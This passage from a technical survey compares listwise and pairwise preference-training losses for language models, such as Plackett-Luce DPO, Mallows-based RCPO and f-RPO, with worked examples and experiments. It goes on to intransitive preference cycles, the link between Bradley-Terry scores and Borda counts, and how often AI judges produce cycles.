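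For rankings of equal length, developers can reasonably choose whichever loss is more convenient, though splitting is safer if they doubt that annotators follow Plackett-Luce. With four responses, splitting is expected to reduce precision by about 6%, which a difference in learning rate or number of passes could easily hide. The choice matters more when lengths vary, because it also changes the weights of prompts. In the first dataset above, switching from the pair-summed to the Plackett-Luce loss lowers the nine-response prompts' share of the total weight from 40% to 26%. An experiment that compared the two losses on such data without adjusting for this would measure the effect of the weights as well as that of the losses.

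## Listwise methods for training language models

Several methods train a language model directly on ranked lists, without using a reward model or splitting the lists into pairs. Their developers usually report better results than pairwise DPO. But their experiments also changed how often the model trained on each response, or how much each comparison counted, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using whole lists.

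### DPO on a whole ranking

Under DPO, the implied score of the response that the annotator ranked in position i is

s(i) = β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

Putting these scores into the Plackett-Luce formula gives the loss for a ranking of k responses:

loss = the sum, over positions i from 1 to k − 1, of [ln(e^s(i) + e^s(i+1) + … + e^s(k)) − s(i)]

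Each term is the loss for one of the annotator's successive choices. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that the unknown quantity that depends only on the prompt cancels at every choice, as it does in a single comparison.

Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, and β is 0.1. Training has so far doubled A's probability, left B's unchanged and halved C's, so the scores are 0.069, 0 and −0.069. The two choices come out as follows:

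- A from all three: 1.072 / 3.005 = 0.357, a loss of 1.031
- B from B and C: 1 / 1.933 = 0.517, a loss of 0.659

The total is 1.690, down from 1.792 before training. The next update pushes A's score up with a strength of 0.643, B's up with 0.150, and C's down with 0.793. C gets the strongest push because it loses both choices, while B loses the first and wins the second.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so training can lower the probabilities of all three responses as long as C's falls most. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, used this loss to train models that describe videos. They had to add a small next-word prediction loss to keep the models' writing from collapsing.

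### RRHF, PRO and LiPO

RRHF (2023) penalizes the model when the probabilities it gives to responses disagree with the ranking. Blume and colleagues tested a simple loss of this type, which averages max(0, lower-ranked response's log-probability − higher-ranked response's log-probability) over all pairs. A pair in the right order adds nothing to the loss, and the loss pushes equally hard on every pair in the wrong order, wherever it stands in the list. Because of the averaging, a prompt's weight does not grow with its number of pairs.

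*Follow the Winners* (2026) describes PRO as applying the Plackett-Luce formula directly to the language model's probabilities. PRO therefore weights prompts and positions much as Plackett-Luce DPO does.

LiPO returns to pairs but gives them unequal weights. Its weighting follows LambdaRank, a method from search engines that weights each pair by how much a ranking measure would change if the two items swapped places. In NDCG, the measure introduced earlier, the value of the item in position i is multiplied by 1/log₂(i + 1). Swapping the first two responses therefore changes the total by 0.369 times their difference in value, and swapping the fourth and fifth changes it by 0.044 times theirs. When those differences are equal, the first two responses get about eight times as much weight as the fourth and fifth.

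### Models of ranked choice

Plackett-Luce is one model of how people choose. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) shows how to turn many others into training losses, an approach called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). An annotator may pick only the best response or rank the top few. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the choice model gives to that pick or ranking.

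Their best results came from a version of the Mallows model, which assumes that each prompt's responses have one true order and that annotators sometimes depart from it. A number φ between 0 and 1 measures how scattered the annotators' choices are. The probability of choosing a response as best is proportional to φ raised to the number of responses that truly rank above it. If φ is 0.5, annotators pick the best of three responses 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%. These figures stay the same whether the best response is slightly or vastly better, because the model uses only the order.

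If the annotator ranks the top t of k responses, the loss is

loss = −ln φ × [the sum, over i from 1 to t − 1, of (k − i) × σ(s(i+1) − s(i)) + the sum, over j from t + 1 to k, of σ(s(j) − s(t))]

The first sum penalizes neighboring ranked responses that are scored in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs near the top of the ranking. The second sum penalizes unranked responses that score above the last ranked one. If an annotator ranks only the top two of five responses, the comparison between first and second has a weight of 4, and each of the three comparisons between the second response and an unranked one has a weight of 1.

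At the start of training, when all scores are equal, these weights largely cancel for the second response. It loses one comparison of weight 4 and wins three of weight 1, so the loss pushes it down exactly as hard as each unranked response. The first update is therefore the same as if the annotator had named only the best response, and ranking a third or fourth response would not change it. Ranks below the first begin to affect the updates only as the scores spread out.

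DPO changes the model most on comparisons it gets badly wrong, whereas the Mallows loss changes it most when two scores are close and very little when the scores strongly contradict the label. The Mallows loss therefore limits the damage from mislabeled pairs but makes the model's real errors harder to correct.

The factor −ln φ gives prompts unequal weights even if all lists have the same length. Tang and Feng estimate it from how predictable the next word is, on average, across the responses. The factor is 2.3 if the average uncertainty is 10% of its maximum and 4.6 if it is 1%, so a prompt with highly predictable responses can count twice as much as one with less predictable responses.

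### Allowing for wrong rankings

Wu and colleagues keep the Plackett-Luce loss but assume that some rankings are wrong. Their loss mixes the observed ranking with the worst possible one:

loss = (1 − ρ) × loss of the observed ranking + ρ × loss of the worst ranking

A developer who distrusts the labels more chooses a larger ρ. The worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest current score to the highest, so the computer does not have to search all the possible rankings, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten responses. In the three-response example, the worst ranking is C, B, A, with a loss of 1.898. If ρ is 0.05, the combined loss is 1.700.

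The extra term keeps score gaps from growing without limit. With two responses and ρ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a 95% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.94. The softer labels that Zhu and colleagues proposed for rare comparisons have a similar effect, but ρ is the same for every prompt.

### Equal total weight for every prompt

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, propose f-RPO, which treats a ranking as two groups of responses, one weighted toward the top of the list and the other toward the bottom. The name refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Training estimates the divergence between the two groups, and in doing so raises the scores of responses that are typical of the first. With one such measure, total variation,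 the loss is

loss = ½ × the sum, over i from 1 to k − 1, of a(i) × [−σ(s(i)) + the sum, over j from i + 1 to k, of b(j, i) × σ(s(j))]

The weight a(i) is proportional to k − i, the number of responses that response i beats. The weight b(j, i) is proportional to j − i, so responses further down the list count more as losers. The a weights sum to 1, and so do the b weights for each i. The total weight of a prompt therefore stays the same however many responses it has, as in the prompt-averaged loss.

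With five responses ranked from best to worst, the weights as winners are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the weights as losers are 0, 0.04, 0.13, 0.29 and 0.54, so the worst response gets the largest net push. A second version, based on reverse KL divergence, uses the same weights but replaces −σ(s(i)) with e^−s(i) and σ(s(j)) with s(j), so it pushes much harder on a preferred response whose probability has fallen.

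### Using the size of reward differences

A ranking does not record how much better one response is than the next. When a reward model does the judging, the developer has this information and can use it. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, do so for diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, converts the rewards of the k images for a prompt into weights:

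w(i) = e^(reward(i)/τ) / (the sum of e^(reward(j)/τ) over all k images) − 1/k

The weights sum to zero, so images above the group's standard get positive weights and the rest get negative ones. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the weights are +0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. A smaller τ concentrates the positive weight on the winner. The loss is

loss = −(the sum of w(i) × s(i)) + (λ/k) × (the sum of s(i)²)

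Here s(i) measures how much better the new model removes noise from image i than the original model does. The second term penalizes large scores, and λ sets its strength.

At the start of training, the total upward push from a prompt is always less than 1, so long lists have little extra weight. However, the loss is lowest at s(i) = k × w(i)/(2λ), which grows with the number of images, k, because the penalty is averaged over the images while the reward term is summed. If the winner has nearly all the positive weight, its target is (k − 1)/(2λ), so the winner among nine images has a target 2.7 times as high as the winner among four. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting λ to the number of images. Lists in their dataset vary in length, so a single λ allows larger changes for prompts with more images.

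### Prompt weights and list positions

The table below compares the losses early in training, when the scores are still nearly equal but already in the right order. For losses built from comparisons, a prompt's weight is the total weight of its comparisons. For f-RPO and Diffusion LAIR, a prompt's weight is the total weight pushing scores up. The last column gives the push on each of five responses, from best to worst, scaled so that the largest is 1.

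| Method | Weight of a nine-response prompt relative to a four-response one | Push on responses 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs, summed | 6.0 | +1.00, +0.50, 0, −0.50, −1.00 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 3.2 | +0.62, +0.43, +0.17, −0.22, −1.00 |
| Robust Plackett-Luce, ρ = 0.05 | 3.2 | +0.59, +0.43, +0.18, −0.20, −1.00 |
| Pairs weighted by NDCG, as in LambdaRank | 2.3 | +1.00, +0.16, −0.15, −0.39, −0.62 |
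| Mallows, top two ranked | 3.0 | +1.00, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Mallows, full ranking | 6.0 | +1.00, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| f-RPO | 1.0 | +0.74, +0.48, +0.13, −0.34, −1.00 |
| Diffusion LAIR, small τ | 1.2 | +1.00, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |

The NDCG row assumes that the responses are evenly spaced in quality, and the Mallows rows omit the factor −ln φ. Switching from pairs to lists does not by itself give prompts equal weight, because the Mallows loss on full rankings gives long lists as much extra weight as the pair-summed loss does. f-RPO, by contrast, gives every prompt the same weight.

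Listwise methods also differ in which end of the ranking they emphasize. Plackett-Luce DPO and f-RPO mainly push the worst response down, which might suit a developer who wants to suppress rare, very bad responses. The Mallows and NDCG weights mainly push the best response up, which might suit a developer who cares mostly about the best response.

### Results on the same rankings

Tang and Feng ran the fullest comparison. For about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses each and had a reward model rank them. They then trained the language model on these rankings in several ways. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the results with answers from older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

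| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 hours |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 11.5 hours |
| Plackett-Luce DPO, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 3.5 hours |
| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 1.5 hours |
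| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 hours |

The second and third rows use the same preference information, and the model trained with the listwise loss scores 9.2 points higher on AlpacaEval and 6.2 higher on Arena-Hard. But Tang and Feng did not hold a prompt's total weight or the amount of training fixed. Naming the top two of five responses implies seven comparisons, and DPO on all seven took nearly eight times as long as DPO on only the best and worst responses. It also produced a worse model. Lost information can't explain that, because the seven comparisons include the best against the worst. A more likely cause is repeated training on the same responses, which also made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

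Plackett-Luce scored 7.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than DPO on a single pair, but 1.1 points lower after adjusting for length. Much of the raw gain therefore seems to come from longer answers. The Mallows loss gained 8.5 points over DPO when both used only the best and worst responses, and ranking the top two added another 4.3. Most of its advantage came from the change of loss, which includes weighting prompts by −ln φ. The team did not test the Mallows loss without that factor, so part of the gain may come from reweighting prompts.

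The results also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, DPO won 25.9%, Plackett-Luce DPO 24.9% and the Mallows loss with the top two 25.8%. The Mallows loss on a single pair did best, with 27.4%. With Gemma-2-9B-it as the base model, the Mallows loss with the top two still had a small lead over DPO, 51.0% to 49.4%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

Haldar and colleagues matched the amount of training more closely. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,675 prompts with five responses each. An update covered 16 rankings under Plackett-Luce DPO and 160 comparisons, ten per ranking, under ordinary DPO. The number of updates was the same. They measured how well each model's probabilities reproduced the reward model's ranking of new responses, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship:

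| Model size | Before training | DPO, all pairs | Plackett-Luce DPO | f-RPO, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| 7 billion | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |

Plackett-Luce improved on pairs by only 0.005 to 0.014, and for the middle model the gain is within the statistical uncertainty. The total weight of a prompt again differed between the losses. For a prompt with five responses, the ten comparisons have a combined weight of 1 if the pairwise loss is averaged over comparisons, while the Plackett-Luce loss gives the prompt a weight of about 5.4 when scores are equal. However, the optimizer used here, which is related to InstructGPT's, cancels most of a constant factor like this. That makes this test the fairest of the group, and its gains are the smallest.

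f-RPO has a larger lead, but the experiment did not include f-RPO trained on pairs, so the gain could come from the divergence, the position weights or the use of lists. Haldar and colleagues also compared the trained models' written answers with those of the 1.5-billion-parameter base model. The total-variation version of f-RPO won 81.2% of these comparisons, and Plackett-Luce DPO won 56.5%. The base models had no earlier instruction training, so the win rates partly measure whether a model learned to answer at all. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, for example, the Plackett-Luce model repeated the question and then a single token until it reached the length limit, while both f-RPO models answered that it was the Chihuahua.

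Wu and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce with DPO using the four responses that UltraFeedback provides for each prompt. They measured Kendall's tau, the share of new pairs that a model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. For Qwen3-8B, tau was 0.362 with Plackett-Luce and 0.316 with DPO, or 68% and 66% of pairs ordered correctly. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO scored slightly higher, 0.298 to 0.288. DPO trained on chosen and rejected responses instead of the whole ranking, so the two methods differed in both the information they used from each prompt and the weight they gave it.

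Only one of these comparisons, by Blume and colleagues, used human judges. They had an AI model add errors one at a time to a correct video caption, which produced a chain of captions in a known order. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the model trained on whole chains with Plackett-Luce 56% of the time and the DPO model, which was trained on only the top two captions of each chain, 44% of the time. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Another method used the whole chain but treated all captions below the first as equal losers, and people preferred it 47% of the time, against 53% for Plackett-Luce. An AI judge also scored captions from a model trained with the pair-averaged loss described earlier, which uses the whole order. They received 7.58 out of 10 for relevance and 7.72 for descriptiveness, compared with 7.67 and 7.72 for Plackett-Luce.

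Diffusion LAIR clearly beat Diffusion-DPO, the pairwise method for images, but Wang and colleagues compared their model with a published one instead of training both on the same labels. Their test of Diffusion LAIR with different kinds of labels is more informative. Training with full reward scores raised PickScore, the reward it used, from 21.24 to 21.99 on test prompts. Training only on which image won raised it to 21.94, over 90% of the gain from full scores. Training on the full order, with evenly spaced values in place of the rewards, raised it only to 21.73. The lower score does not show that the order is harmful, since evenly spaced values also change how strongly the weights favor the winner.

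None of the experiments on text held total prompt weight fixed. They all gave every prompt the same number of responses, so unequal list lengths can't explain their gains, but they also didn't test how the methods behave when lengths vary. A cleaner experiment would use rankings of two to nine responses, keep the pairs from each ranking in one update, and scale both losses so that each prompt had the same total weight.

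### When pairs may be better

Pairs are simpler to use because the common training libraries accept them without changes. Tang and Feng had to modify the DPO trainer in Hugging Face's library to train on lists.

A pair also takes less memory than a list. The model has to process every response in a list before it can calculate the loss, so fewer prompts fit into a batch. Tang and Feng found that training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of responses, and Wang and colleagues capped the length of their lists to save memory. Methods that fit several groups of annotators at once need even more computation. According to *MoPLEx* (2026), they need one pass through the model for every combination of group and response, or 15 passes for three groups and five responses. The paper proposes an approximation to avoid most of these passes. The savings from using pairs apply when a developer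 trains on one pair per ranking, such as the best response against the worst. Training on all pairs as separate records took Tang and Feng more than three times as long as training on lists.

The middle of a ranking is often unreliable, and training on a single pair of very different responses avoids using it. In Tang and Feng's tests with five responses, extending the ranking from the top two to the top four changed the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.0% to 51.1% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 37.2% to 37.4%, both within the margin of error. Haldar and colleagues found that longer rankings helped, but they had kept only prompts whose neighboring responses differed clearly in reward. This filter removed about 40% of the complete rankings, including many ties.

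Wu and colleagues tested the effect of noise by swapping the two closest neighbors in every training ranking. For Qwen3-8B, tau fell from 0.362 to 0.322 with Plackett-Luce and from 0.316 to 0.281 with DPO, so Plackett-Luce still scored higher. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO still scored higher, at 0.261 against 0.244. When they instead moved a worse response to first place in every ranking, both methods nearly failed, but Plackett-Luce did better with both models, scoring 0.103 against 0.039 for Qwen3-8B. This makes sense because the other three responses were still in the right order. The robust version of Plackett-Luce with ρ = 0.05 raised the Qwen3-8B result to 0.146 but slightly lowered its result on clean data, from 0.362 to 0.347.

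Longer lists also brought no reliable gain when the language model wrote new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. With Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response 25.0% of the time after training on two responses per prompt, and 23.8% after training on four. Allowing for wrong rankings (ρ = 0.05) raised these figures to 27.7% with two responses and 28.9% with four. This allowance helped more than the two extra responses did.

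## Intransitive preferences and how a single score resolves them

Every loss described so far gives each response to a prompt a single score, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. But sometimes most comparisons favor A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can match all three majorities. Which response gets the highest score in that case depends on the weight of each annotator and each pair of responses.

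### Cycles from one judge and from several

A single ranking can't contain a cycle, because the annotator has to put all the responses in one order. An annotator who judges pairs separately can produce one. Suppose an annotator picks whichever of two responses is better on at least two of three qualities, and three responses place as follows:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
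| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

An annotator who compares responses two at a time can prefer A to B for accuracy and friendliness, B to C for accuracy and brevity, and C to A for brevity and friendliness. If a developer asks for a ranking instead, the annotator has to break this cycle by reversing at least one preference, and the three comparisons taken from the ranking will look consistent. Rankings like those that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT therefore hide any cycles that separate judgments would have shown.

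Cycles can reappear when a developer pools rankings from several annotators, even if each annotator is completely consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's writings on church elections in the 13th century. Condorcet later formalized it as the voting paradox. Three annotators are enough:

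- Annotator 1 ranks A, B, C
- Annotator 2 ranks B, C, A
- Annotator 3 ranks C, A, B

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so every majority is 2 to 1. Each response wins three comparisons and loses three, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

### How weights decide the winner of a cycle

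If the first annotator counts twice, A wins five comparisons, B four and C three, so A gets the highest score. The next table shows the fitted Bradley-Terry scores for this and several other weightings of the same three rankings, with the middle score set to zero.

| Comparisons used | Wins of A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
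| Annotator 1 counted twice | 5, 4, 3 | +0.34 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Annotator 1 at half weight | 2, 2.5, 3 | −0.27 | 0 | +0.27 |
| A against C left out | 2, 3, 1 | +0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| A against B left out | 1, 2, 3 | −0.69 | +0.69 | 0 |
| B against C left out | 3, 1, 2 | 0 | −0.69 | +0.69 |

Doubling the first annotator's weight puts A first and turns the majority for C over A into a tie, but a smaller increase also puts A first. With a weight of 1.5, C still beats A by 2 to 1.5 and the cycle remains, yet A has the most wins and the highest score. A comes first at any weight above 1, and C comes first at any weight below 1.

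The choice of loss alone could produce the half-weight row. Suppose annotator 1 also saw a fourth response and ranked it last. That ranking yields six comparisons, while the other two annotators' rankings yield three each. If the developer counts every comparison equally, A, B and C remain tied. If the developer averages the comparisons within each ranking, annotator 1's comparisons count 1/6 each, the other annotators' count 1/3 each, and C comes first.

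The last three rows keep the annotators' weights equal but each leave out one pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this case to show that the fitted reward depends on which pairs a dataset contains. Without the comparisons between A and C, the scores put A first and give it an 80% chance of beating C, although two of the three annotators prefer C. Leaving out a different pair puts B or C first instead. This is an extreme form of the misspecification discussed earlier.

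### Why Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count, the voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others, gives the same order as Bradley-Terry training if the dataset compares every pair equally often, and the gradient shows why. As explained earlier, each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. At the minimum of the loss these pushes cancel, which means that for every response i

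number of wins = m × (the sum, over all other responses j, of σ(r(i) − r(j)))

where m is the number of comparisons per pair. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model expects. It is larger for a response with a higher score, so the response with the most wins must have the highest score. Procaccia and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with first noticing this connection. In the table above, the first three rows follow the Borda order. The last three do not, because they leave out a pair. B has the most wins when A and C never meet, but A gets the highest score.

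A Borda count depends on which options are on the list. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and their favorite colors. If the only options are red and blue, two people prefer red and three prefer blue, so blue wins. When green is added, the first two people rank red, green, blue, and the other three rank blue, red, green. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but red now leads with seven pairwise wins, while blue has six and green has two.

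If these colors were responses to a prompt, Bradley-Terry training would give red a 58% chance of beating blue, although 60% of the annotators prefer blue. Training on whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss makes the error slightly worse, giving red a 62% chance. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and blue beats each of the other colors by 3 to 2. Adding a third response to the rankings was enough to reverse the order of the first two responses' scores.

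Red may be a better compromise than blue, however, because two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Unlike a simple majority vote, the Borda count takes this into account. But it can do so only by comparing both with the other responses on the list, which in preference training are whatever a language model happened to write.

### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicate responses can have the same effect as green in the color example. Procaccia and colleagues construct a case with three types of annotators, each following a Bradley-Terry model with its own strengths. 40% of annotators tend to prefer A to B to C, 30% tend to prefer C to A to B, and 30% tend to prefer B to C to A. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time.

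| | Average win rate, three responses | Average win rate with a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 51% |
| B | 50% | 54% |
| C | 47% | 48% |

The averages include a response's 50% rate against itself. A has the highest score at first. Adding a copy of C gives B another opponent that it usually beats and A another that it usually loses to, so B then has the highest score. The copy adds no information about what annotators want, and C does not have the highest score in either case.

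The remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Procaccia and colleagues first turn each response into a point in space, so that similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset, and a comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. In a square with responses at three corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-duplicate of the third response is added beside it, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. In the example with A, B and C, if the three responses start with equal weights, an exact copy of C would take half of C's weight, and A would stay first.

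In the team's case study, the responses were descriptions of Paris, and the simulated annotators valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With the standard loss, descriptions focused on romance scored highest on average in the original dataset, but adding near-duplicates moved art into first place. The researchers note that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct groups, and the experiment doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in real datasets.

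The remedy also assumes that every annotator gives similar scores to responses with similar text. This is reasonable when two responses differ by an adjective, but not when one of them has a wrong digit in a dose of medicine. Two responses that differ only in that digit would share one weight, even though the comparison between them may be the most useful one in the dataset.

### How often judges produce cycles

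If a judge decided three comparisons by flipping a coin, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles, a rate of 25%. Researchers have mostly measured AI judges, whose cycles range from rare to nearly as common as this:

| Judge | Material | Share of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | General instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers to questions | 4.7% |
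| Llama-4 | Long answers to questions | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers to questions | 15.3% |

The first two rows come from Xu, Ruis and colleagues' *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They took prompts from AlpacaEval and four groups of three language models, and had each judge compare the responses within a group two at a time. AI judges often favor a response because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders, asked twice for each order, and averaged the answers. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models were about equally good.

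For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was about the same in all four groups. Swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of its preferences on over 96% of prompts, so it was mostly reacting to their position. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where the order made no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effect of position but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties also led to more cycles, while a checklist of criteria led to slightly fewer.

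The other three rows come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which tested judges on questions that need several sentences of explanation. Its material differs from AlpacaEval's, so the small difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo means little. All these judges are well behind the best models of late 2026.

There is much less evidence about people. Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier reports of cycles in human preference data but give no rate. Chawla and colleagues analyzed people's answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. A mixture of three orderings described the answers well. One, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and others of high status, and a third had the remaining 15%. Such disagreement can create cycles in pooled data, as it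 does with the three annotators, but they did not measure how often this happens or how often one person would give cyclic answers when asked about pairs separately.

### Whether the cycles are noise

A common reply is that a judge has one underlying order and sometimes makes mistakes. Mistakes alone can produce cycles. If three responses are spaced one point apart and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, 12.7% of sets of three independent comparisons will form a cycle. If they are spaced two points apart, 2.8% will. This model would produce GPT-4-Turbo's rates of 4.0% to 8.5% with gaps of about 1.8 to 1.3 points, so mistakes alone could explain those rates.

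Two other results from Xu and colleagues support the idea that cycles come from mistakes. First, GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common among models of similar quality, where mistakes are most likely. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) also notes that cycles are ubiquitous among nearly equal options. Second, when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all prompts, they found no cycle in any of the 1,140 groups of three that can be formed from 20 language models. This would be expected if mistakes on different prompts cancel out, although real cycles that run in different directions on different prompts would cancel out too.

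*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that doesn't count against noise as the cause of cycles, although the paper presents it as evidence that does. Three small open models judged which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the lists grew longer, whereas in a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores it would have fallen toward zero. But the researchers made their shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full list, and a random subset has on average the same share of cycles as the whole, whatever causes the cycles.

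At least some of Qwen2.5-7B's cycles in the same experiment may be systematic. If cycles were only noise, a model with more of them should also produce less stable rankings. Qwen2.5-7B had the most cycles on three of the four datasets, yet its rankings were the most consistent between runs on all four.

Chawla and colleagues tested the reply most directly. They used seven open models as judges to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated every comparison with four wordings and in both orders. The usual noise models have a property called strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a judge picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The team measured how far the judges fell short of this minimum on average, then compared that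 shortfall with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets in which one ordering plus noise produced all the answers.

The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and they persisted when the team looked at each combination of wording and order separately. In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The typical excess over the simulations was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

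This rules out the usual kind of noise around a single ordering for these models. It doesn't show that cycles are common, because the test also detects milder inconsistencies. A judge that picks A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, fails the test even though its preferences don't form a cycle. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated across items could also explain some of the results.

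The inconsistencies can also reflect factual confusion rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B gave inconsistent answers about the size of Denver, which came third in some of the orderings fitted to its answers and 41st in the main one. Triples that included Denver violated the property 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of up to five orderings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ordering, but an ordering in such a mixture can reflect a persistent mistake.

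For AI judges, then, the reply probably explains many cycles but not all of them. More judgments per pair would remove cycles caused by random mistakes, but not cycles like that of the three annotators, who disagree without making mistakes.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A developer can avoid fitting a score to each response by training a pairwise preference model, a network that reads both responses and predicts which one annotators will prefer. On the three-annotator cycle, it can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of two thirds.

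Reading every pair takes much more computation than scoring each response once. The General Preference Model, or GPM, reduces the computation by giving each response a short list of numbers. In the simplest form, two numbers define an arrow in a plane. The log-odds that A beats B equal the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A's arrow to B's. Three arrows of length 0.89 that point 120 degrees apart reproduce the cycle's 2-to-1 odds, because the product of two lengths is about 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.866 ≈ 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

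Two dimensions are not enough to represent a cycle of three responses plus a fourth that beats them all. The fourth arrow could beat the other three only if they all lay within half a turn on one side of it, but arrows that form a cycle are spread over more than half a turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests this combination. The researchers took UltraFeedback responses rated on several qualities, chose three that each beat the next on a different quality, and added a fourth that beat the others on all of them. The models first learned to recognize the best response, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. They then learned the cycle, except for a two-dimensional GPM, which never did, as the geometry predicts. HRC, the paper's own model, has separate parts for the overall order and for cycles, and reached a higher final accuracy. But the researchers built these cycles into the data,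 so the result doesn't show that real preference datasets need such a model.

If a pairwise model can match every pair's probability, the pair weights that Pukdee and colleagues identified in Bradley-Terry training no longer decide the result. Comparing A with B ten times as often as B with C only makes its estimate for A and B more precise. Annotator weights still matter because they determine the probabilities. If annotator 1 counts twice, the correct probability that A beats B is 75% instead of 67%.

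Selecting pairs by rank can still mislead such a model. If a developer keeps only the best and worst response from each of the three rankings, the remaining comparisons are A over C, B over A and C over B. The model would then learn the opposite of the majority preference for every pair.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A preference model predicts which of two responses annotators will prefer, but a language model still has to decide what to write. Nash learning from human feedback treats this as a game between two language models. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that the first response wins. One model tries to raise this probability and the other to lower it:

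max over π, min over π′ of: P(π beats π′) − τ × drift(π) + τ × drift(π′)

π and π′ are the two language models, drift is the distance from the original model that ordinary reinforcement learning also penalizes, and τ plays the role of β. Training seeks a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its own behavior. In practice, a language model can play against a version of itself. According to Pásztor and colleagues, getting training to converge can be difficult because each player's opponent keeps changing.

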